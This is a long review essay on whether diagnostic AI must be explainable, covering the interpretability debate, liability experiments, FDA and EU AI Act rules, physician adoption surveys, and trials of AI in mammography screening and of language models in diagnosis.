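A hospital that wanted to show doctors a local record would have to decide what counts as a similar patient. A narrow definition leaves few cases. If a model has been right for eight of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A broad definition gives a more precise estimate, but one closer to the overall accuracy that did not help. The hospital would also need to know the correct diagnosis for each earlier patient, which usually means paying specialists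 to label cases.

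## Must a diagnosis be explainable? The argument, liability and the law

Computer scientists, doctors and philosophers disagree about whether a model's record with similar patients is enough reason for a doctor to trust it without knowing how it reached its answer. Neither the United States nor the European Union bans opaque models. In the United States, some software can avoid federal review if it shows clinicians the basis for its advice. In the European Union, makers of most diagnostic AI will have to help users interpret its output.

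### Should hospitals use only interpretable models?

The best-known case against opaque models comes from a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The argument, which appeared in a journal in 2019, runs roughly like this:

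1. A mistake in a high-stakes decision can do grave harm, so people must be able to check the model's reasoning.
2. A post-hoc explanation is not a proper check. If it always matched the model, it could replace the model. Since it does not, it must be wrong about some patients, and the doctor cannot tell which.
3. A developer who tries can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
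4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Rudin supports it by arguing that many different models often predict about equally well from the same data, and that a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. The pneumonia records fit this argument, since the readable models came within a point or two of the best opaque ones. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model, and they complain that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one. That complaint is fair, because a hospital cannot know how much accuracy it would give up until someone has tried.

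The best reply concerns images, where nobody can write a short, readable formula over pixels. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical examples from its training and shows the user the matches. A radiologist could see that the network had matched a shadow to a known tumour. But convolutional layers still determine which patches count as similar, and the radiologist cannot see why they matched these two. The network is easier to inspect than most, but it cannot be read like a rule.

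Rudin and Carlson also count a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple its formula is. By that definition, Epic's first sepsis model was a black box to anyone outside the company and its customers. A company can remove this kind of opacity by publishing the formula, without making the model less accurate.

### Does medicine already rely on black boxes?

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replied that medicine has never required the kind of explanation that critics demand of models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were right to use both because experience and trials had shown that they worked. Theories about causes have often turned out to be false, including the one about bacteria eating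 glucose in meningitis. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, good evidence that something works should count for more than an account of how it works.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network's accuracy can change with the scanner, the mix of patients and how staff take the pictures. Drug trials also usually measure what happens to patients, while most tests of diagnostic networks measure only whether the output was correct. London does ask for models to be validated for each specific use, a standard that many models on sale would fail.

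Knowing a mechanism also helps doctors predict when a treatment will go wrong. Aspirin hinders clotting, so a surgeon has reason to worry about it before an operation. If nobody understands how a network reaches its answers, doctors have no such warning that it may fail on an unfamiliar kind of patient.

### Is testing a better safeguard than explanation?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but, unlike her, conclude that validation should come first. A heat map does not show what the network found, so people tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for, and the map reassures them whether or not the network is right. Thorough testing on varied patients directly measures what the doctor needs to know.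 Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore see explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults.

The experiments with clinicians largely support Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps. The strongest objection to their position is that testing can also miss problems. Tests at many hospitals can miss a network's reliance on chest tubes, and learning the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data even improved test results. People found both problems by examining what a model had learned. Ghassemi and colleagues would allow this as an audit, but not as a safeguard at the bedside.

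In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), the philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can justifiably believe a model's output if a reliable process produced it. The signs of reliability are that developers have validated the model, its results hold up under small changes, it has a good record, and experts' knowledge went into building it. They point out that if a second algorithm is used to explain the first, someone must then explain the second. They add that a justified belief about the diagnosis does not settle what the doctor should do for the patient.

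This theory has to specify which patients the process is reliable for. A model may do well for patients in general but badly for those who have had lung surgery, and a patient who has had lung surgery belongs to both groups. Even if reliability is the right ground for trust, choosing the group in which to measure it may require some idea of what the model depends on. Few people would think to test a network separately on patients without chest tubes unless they already suspected that it relied on the tubes.

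### What does a doctor owe the patient?

A separate argument rests on the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. Consent means little unless the patient knows the facts that matter to the decision, and the reason for a diagnosis seems to be one of them. A doctor who relied on an opaque model cannot tell the patient how it reached its diagnosis. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, describe this as a limit on both informed consent and the doctor's ability to justify the decision.

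Patients routinely consent to treatment based on blood tests whose chemistry nobody has explained to them. They need to know what the doctor thinks is wrong, how likely that is, and what the alternatives are. A doctor using an opaque model with a known error rate can tell them all of this. However, the patient loses the chance to dispute the reasoning. If a model recommends surgery partly because the record wrongly lists an earlier cancer, the patient could correct the mistake only if told that the model had used that entry. A list of the model's inputs would be enough, even if nobody could follow the calculation.

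*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, distinguishes telling patients that AI was used from explaining how it works. American courts already consider a change of surgeon, a trainee's participation, or an outside firm's reading of a scan relevant to consent. The Note argues that patients should likewise be told when AI has played a meaningful part in the diagnosis, beyond that of a background tool. It bases this argument on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. The proposed rule would not require a technical explanation or let patients veto the use of AI.

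Patient autonomy gets much less attention than explanation in research on the ethics of medical AI. Martinho and colleagues assigned each of 187 papers to one main theme, which was transparency and explainability for 34.8% of them and patient autonomy for 8.6%. Their method probably widened the gap, because they selected papers by counting keywords, and five of the 22 highest-scoring terms concerned transparency or explanation, compared with three for autonomy and consent.

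### Following or overriding the machine in court

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, failed in it, and so caused the injury. Courts compare the doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. Because the law tends to protect doctors who give standard care, some legal scholars predicted that doctors would avoid following unusual advice from AI.

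*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 American adults acting as jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. They rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

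| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

(The paper prints the 6.1 as 60.07, an evident slip for 6.07.)

When a doctor departed from standard care by giving an unusual dose, both the American adults and the German physicians rated the doctor significantly higher if the AI had advised it. When the AI advised the unusual dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. These results are mild evidence against the prediction, because the differences are all less than one point and the participants rated a single written case instead of reaching a verdict after a trial.

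Radiologists seem to face a greater risk when they override a program. A study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

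| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer jurors ruled against a radiologist who had overridden the AI if they also learned the AI's error rate.

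The radiologist was wrong in every version of these cases. When a radiologist correctly overrides a false alarm, there is usually no injured patient to sue, so real juries will also mostly see the overrides that failed. It may therefore be safest for the radiologist to order another scan whenever the program flags something. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries that this would raise costs and make patients anxious.

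Radiologists may reduce the risk by reading a scan before seeing the AI's warning and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan was read only once, with the warning already on it, compared with 53% when it was read both before and after the warning appeared. Two readings take more time, which many radiology departments do not have.

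None of these experiments varied whether the AI gave reasons, so they cannot show whether an explanation would help a doctor in court. It could help a doctor who followed bad advice by making the decision look carefully considered, but it could hurt one who overrode good advice, since a lawyer could point to the reason the doctor had ignored.

### Who else might be liable?

Experts told Bettelheim that few legal precedents show how AI might change malpractice in a field like radiology. Most such cases settle out of court, and the rest take years. In its discussion of Britain and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2020 that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for medical AI. Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers, who noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than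 the companies that sell AI, the hospitals that adopt it or the regulators.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that if nobody can tell why a program missed a tumour, a court will struggle to decide whether the developer tested it badly or the doctor relied on it carelessly. But some of the evidence lies outside the model. Test records would show whether the developer had tried the program on similar patients, and hospital records would show whether staff had followed the instructions for using it.

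In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also opposes contract terms that shift the cost of claims away from vendors. In November the AMA called for laws to shield physicians who use a product as intended, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*. It wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harm caused by products they require doctors to use. It also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. These demands on developers are closer to what Ghassemi and colleagues ask for than to Rudin's position.

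Fear of liability can fade with use. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated a program that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Before the program was introduced, radiologists named liability as their main legal and ethical worry. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it because they knew the patient's history and had earlier images to compare. No lawsuit has tested their confidence, though in England a judge would normally decide such a case without a jury.

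### The American test: can the doctor review the basis?

US law gives developers a direct reason to make their software explainable. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions, all of which software must meet to be excluded. The table applies them to a program like MYCIN and to a network that reads X-rays.

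| Condition | A program like MYCIN | A network that reads X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Met: the doctor types in the findings | Not met |
| Works from medical information, such as symptoms and test results | Met | Not met |
| Supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Probably met | Not met if it gives a specific diagnosis |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Partly met, but not for urgent decisions | Depends on what the maker discloses |

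The fourth condition resembles what MYCIN's builders tried to achieve with WHY and HOW. The FDA gives an example close to MYCIN's task, a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Small alert rules for drug interactions and allergies can also be exempt from regulation as devices, provided the doctor can see what they are based on.

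MYCIN itself might still fail the fourth condition. The FDA says that software for urgent decisions cannot meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. Bacteraemia and meningitis can kill quickly, so a doctor might have to act before reading MYCIN's chain of rules. For the same reason, a sepsis alarm counts as a device even if its formula is short.

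To the FDA, the basis of a recommendation includes more than an explanation of the calculation. The guidance recommends that developers name the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, report the results, and show how the advice relates to the particular patient. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to suggest what to do after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth condition partly because the doctor cannot tell which variables most influenced the advice. It also fails for two reasons that don't concern the model's reasoning: the doctor cannot tell which facts it used or how well the test data represented different patients.

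A neural network that works from typed facts could therefore pass in principle. The guidance lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and applies the same standard whether or not the software is complex or secret. It does not specify whether a SHAP chart would be enough to show which variables mattered. If it would be, a developer could meet the condition with an explanation that doctors find convincing but that misrepresents the associations the model has learned.

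Under the condition on images, a program that analyses X-rays is a device even if it is fully readable, so its maker gains no exemption by explaining it. The FDA can still authorise an opaque image reader, as it did with IDx-DR.

The FDA has relaxed its reading of the law but kept the condition on independent review. In a chart issued with its 2022 guidance, the agency classed software that produces risk scores, probabilities or urgent outputs as a device. Under its 2026 guidance, it will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation makes medical sense and the software meets the other conditions. This applies, for example, to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA would still regulate software that makes a prediction for the next 24 hours.

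*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, with much the same effect, and still has not defined "time-critical". The agency issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

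### The European rules and their later dates

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no similar exemption for software that gives reasons. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says this rule covers the vast majority of such devices, including software for reading scans and supporting clinical decisions.

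Article 13 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the hospitals using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding or stopping the system. Neither article requires an interpretable model. A network with clear instructions and a heat map might well comply, although heat maps did little to help clinicians notice a biased model.

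These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A product on the market before that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

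The duties could also shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit them because device law already gives equal protection. The industry group MedTech Europe, which had wanted device law alone to govern medical AI, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not. Taylor Wessing notes that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act a limited role.

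The Act gives patients less than its language on transparency suggests. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role AI played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. But this right applies only to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage and excludes most diagnostic devices.

Rule-based programs get no general exemption either. The 2026 regulation lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that outside bodies may have to assess. A modern MYCIN for non-urgent infections might avoid FDA review by showing doctors its rules and the evidence behind them. In Europe, it would face the same duties as a neural network if device law required an outside assessment.

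## What clinicians use and decline, 2023 to 2026

American physicians have taken up AI quickly since 2023, mostly for paperwork and reading. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% said they used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Only 17% used one to help with diagnosis. Clinicians therefore no longer resist AI in general, though they may still resist using it for diagnosis.

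The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* gives a higher figure of 81% for physicians who "use AI in their practices", but the survey report describes the 81% as awareness or use. It includes another 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

Even the lower figures aren't strictly comparable from year to year. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for doctors who were unsure, and the list of tools grew from 15 to 17 by 2026. Doctors interested in AI may also have been more likely to volunteer for the surveys. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a near doubling in three years.

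### Paperwork, diagnosis and products on sale

The AMA asked physicians which uses of AI they had brought into their practice.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
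| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors' reported use of research summaries tripled in two years. These summaries blur the boundary between clerical and clinical work, because a doctor who requests a summary of treatments for a rare infection is getting advice much like MYCIN's. The survey question also did not measure how often doctors used each tool, so a doctor who uses a summary once a month counts the same as one who uses a summary for every patient.

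The 17% is an average across all specialties, and reading scans isn't most physicians' main job. Radiologists use AI more. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, nearly half of the 572 respondents were using it, compared with a fifth in 2018. But only about 2% of members replied, so the true share could be much lower.

The number of products on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices is a poor guide to what doctors do with AI. By July 2025 the list had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology. An entry means that a company may sell the product in the United States, but it doesn't show that any hospital has bought it or that radiologists look at its output. The list also omits much of the software in the AMA's table, because programs that draft notes or summarise papers are not usually medical devices.

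Another American survey found the same preference for reading and writing tasks. *Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the answers of 335 health professionals, 62.7% of whom used large language models or planned to. While 73.4% valued the models for literature reviews, a smaller majority of 57% supported their use in clinical decisions. Yesil writes that these professionals are not using the models to diagnose patients, but the figures don't establish that. The respondents came from a mailing list about health innovation, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most of their colleagues.

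### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden provides some of the best evidence on an image-reading network in ordinary care. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group:

1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
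2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.
3. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

The main question was how many women would have an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting these cancers is a better test of screening than counting the tumours it finds, because they include the ones it missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The interval cancer totals in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

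| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and 1.18 is just inside that limit, so the trial met its goal. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a 12% difference. AusDoc nevertheless reported in its headline that AI "cuts" them by 12%.

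The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The table implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. If the 76 extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. They fell by 11, and even at the favourable end of the plausible range the fall would have been only about 33.

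Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, or never. Finding a dangerous tumour early may save a life, but treatment only does harm if the tumour would never have caused trouble. Lund University says that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which could be of either kind. Longer follow-up could help to show which they were, and the trial has not yet shown any effect on deaths.

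The saving in work is clearer. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, and breast radiologists are in short supply. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. The software gives radiologists a score and some marks, hardly more explanation than the ImageChecker gave in 1998. But the ImageChecker added marks for radiologists to check without reducing their reading. The Swedish method would not save a second reading either in a country such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

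Sweden's adoption of neural networks is good evidence that opacity doesn't keep them out of clinics. It is weaker evidence about what radiologists think, since a region can introduce the software even if some of them don't trust it.

### Language models as diagnostic aids

Randomised trials have found less benefit when doctors use a language model to work out a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 American physicians. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Experts marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The marks covered the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical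 AI*.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. The physicians gained little or nothing from using GPT-4, although it scored 92% by itself.

Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians asked poor questions, stuck with their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations. It used GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model would score above 92%, but that would not by itself make doctors better at using its advice.

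A second trial asked 92 physicians how they would manage the patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.2, and added about 119 seconds per case. A doctor who used it for 20 patients a day would spend about 40 extra minutes. The Leeds abdominal pain program took even longer per patient, and doctors found it too slow.

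The management trial may have gone better because choosing a treatment involves many small considerations, and a model can remind a doctor of one without overturning a diagnosis. But the tasks, scoring and available information all differed, so the comparison can't show why.

Results since then have been mixed. The randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit, but students have more to gain from a reminder than specialists do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study that used acted consultations instead of written cases, also describes the earlier evidence on physicians as mixed. Both formats leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard in practice, such as deciding which of a patient's complaints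 to pursue.

### Do doctors lose skill?

A tool that helps doctors may also make them worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how well the doctors did without the software before and after they had become used to it.

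In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). That difference would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. The 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes do not explain the fall.

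The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The study is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance in other places that adopt such tools, but it does not prove that AI erodes skill in general.

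In the AMA survey, 70% of American physicians were concerned about loss of skills in current students and residents, while only 28% had a similar concern about themselves. Concern about their own skills was higher among doctors in their first ten years of practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 years in practice (21%). Older doctors may feel safer because they learned to work without AI, but the experienced Polish endoscopists had also learned without it.

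Making a model interpretable would not obviously protect doctors' skills, because a doctor could stop practising a skill just as easily by leaving it to a short formula that anyone can read.

Loss of skill matters more because doctors may not quickly notice when a program is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes what appears to be the same research, in which medical professionals judged treatments in two scenarios and still leaned towards the AI's view when the results contradicted it. A profession can therefore be reluctant to adopt a program but defer to it too much once it is in use.

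### What clinicians say stops them

Clinicians still often complain, as they did in the 1970s, that software fits poorly into their working day. In *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that a major barrier was software that did not work with patients' electronic records or interrupted the doctor's routine. Cost and lack of training were also barriers. The review did not assess the quality of the studies. It also excluded studies that dealt only with reading images, so it provides little evidence about radiology.

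Clinicians also want to know what to do with a result. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, re-examined 2024 interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop medical AI or introduce it into hospitals. The clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on an output than about how the model worked inside. They wanted to know its limits, which patients it suited and how to weigh it against their own judgement. A model that only repeated what they already knew was of little use to them.

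One of these clinicians explored a model without any explanation of its predictions. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, the doctor would enter an age of 70 and see how the prediction changed. This gives a quick sense of how much age affects the prediction. It does not show that the second prediction is right for the patient, because nobody has tested the model on 80-year-olds entered as 70-year-olds.

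The developers tended to offer performance figures instead. One said doctors know what an AUC is, but most of them probably assume it applies equally to every patient whose data they enter. Giving figures for similar patients could correct this mistake.

The Dutch study is small, and 18 of the 26 invited clinicians did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. Its findings also may not apply to opaque models, because the researchers showed participants sample documents about a Bayesian network (also called a belief network), the kind of model Pathfinder used. Clinicians might have asked more about the inner workings if the example had been a deep network.

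Responsibility mattered to clinicians in both countries. Most of the Dutch clinicians said they could not assess a model themselves and had to trust its developers or the bodies that approved it, yet they would answer for the result. European law requires makers to evaluate their devices clinically, but one doctor complained that it has no step for clinical validation and wanted staged trials like those for drugs. Official approval evidently gave this doctor little reassurance. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures that would make them trust and adopt AI, clear rules on liability ranked highest on average, and 31% put them first.

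Many clinicians distrust the companies as well as the programs. In the survey Yesil describes, 29% trusted technology companies to regulate these tools, 65.4% wanted medical associations to do it, and two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. The AMA found that 71% of physicians were concerned about patients' privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% when using tools their institution provided. Explaining a model's output would not show physicians where the company stores the data.

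### How much opacity matters to them

The evidence on opacity itself is mixed. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez) surveyed 41 health professionals in Navarra, Spain, and interviewed six. The professionals ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as reasons to trust AI, but they still consistently asked for explanations to use in their work. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians called it important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness. Other requirements near the top of the AMA's list are privacy, a way to report problems, malpractice cover and a good connection to patient records.

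Explanations get more weight in studies that show them to participants. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a mock-up of a program meant to predict when treatment would stop controlling the virus. They concluded that explanations and advice the staff could act on were both critical. Only four of the 16 were physicians. The mock-up used three sample patients whose risk levels the researchers had set in advance, so the staff could not judge the program's accuracy, which is the other main reason to trust one.

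In another Spanish study, *Percepções de profissionais sobre a confiança na inteligência artificial médica na Espanha*, Astobiza, Ortega Lozano and Alonso (2025) asked 165 health professionals and students how far they would trust AI in four short invented situations. Those more familiar with AI trusted it more. Two of the situations were closer to a patient's choice, such as whether to take a chatbot's advice on diet, so the answers are only partly about clinical work.

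*The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a set of interviews, describes accuracy as a core condition of trust and reports that trust drops sharply after a mistake. This fits the importance people gave to validation in Navarra and in the AMA survey. But when a researcher asks them directly, people may say they value validation because they know they ought to.

Teaching people about explanations of AI does not seem to settle their worries. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a panel at Geneva University Hospitals that included clinicians, patients, developers and administrators learned what these explanations can and cannot do, but this did not relieve their concerns or much change what they asked for. Of 29 people who answered the first questionnaire, 25 rated transparency important or very important, though 13 had never come across the idea in connection with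 AI. Some of them may have taken "transparency" to mean little more than honesty about how the hospital would use their data, since confidentiality became the top priority in some of the clinical scenarios.

All of these studies record what people said. The Dutch interviews and the Spanish vignettes did not observe doctors in a clinic to see whether those who asked for explanations read them, or whether those who distrusted a program ignored it. The 1980 survey at Stanford had the same weakness, and explanations ranked first there too. Together, the recent answers suggest that opacity is a real complaint but seldom the main one, and that many clinicians want an explanation mainly for help with the patient in front of them.

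### Why do so many doctors accept language models?

A large language model is at least as opaque as a network that reads X-rays, and its written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. If opacity were decisive, doctors should have been slower to accept these models than any earlier kind. Image networks are also widely used, in Swedish screening for example, and few doctors outside radiology have a reason to use one, which explains part of the difference in uptake. It doesn't explain why ordinary physicians took up language models so quickly.

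The most obvious difference is that a doctor can describe a patient to a language model in ordinary words and ask a follow-up question, instead of answering a long series of questions as MYCIN required. This better explains why a doctor would try a language model than why the doctor would believe one. But fluent writing may itself be persuasive, and the experiment on skin disease suggests it can be for people who cannot check the content.

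Search assistants such as OpenEvidence give doctors a better reason to believe an answer, because they link to published papers that doctors can check for support. The links do not show how the model chose those papers or what it left out. They also protect only the doctors who follow them, and the surveys did not measure how many do.

Voluntary use probably matters too. A doctor consults a language model when a question comes up and can close the window if the answer is useless, whereas a sepsis alert arrives unrequested and the doctor has to respond or dismiss it. Ignoring an alert may also look bad in court. But MYCIN would have been voluntary, and its builders still expected doctors to reject it, so the freedom to ignore a program cannot be enough to make it popular.

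How easily clinicians can check AI's output seems to best explain what they use it for. A doctor who has just seen a patient can read a draft note and notice that it records the wrong knee. A chart summary takes longer to check, but the doctor can compare it with the chart. A diagnosis the doctor would not have thought of is much harder to check, and only 17% of physicians use AI for help with diagnosis. In Navarra, too, professionals trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for clinical decisions, regardless of their experience with it.

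The surveys don't show whether easy checking or low risk reassures doctors, because tasks that are easy to check also tend to be those where a mistake does least harm. Checking also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that software that listens to a consultation and writes the note reduced clerical work in several studies, but sometimes invented content, which gave doctors more to verify. If doctors stop checking because the notes are usually right, they lose the safeguard that made the tool acceptable.

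Familiarity may be as important as any of these. About 77% of the physicians in the AMA survey used AI at least once a week outside work, and 35% used it every day. Few people ever had a rule-based expert system or an X-ray network at home. Doctors who use a model regularly learn roughly where it is reliable, at least on everyday questions. The Spanish vignette study links familiarity with trust, but trust could also lead to familiarity, since people who trust AI are more likely to use it.

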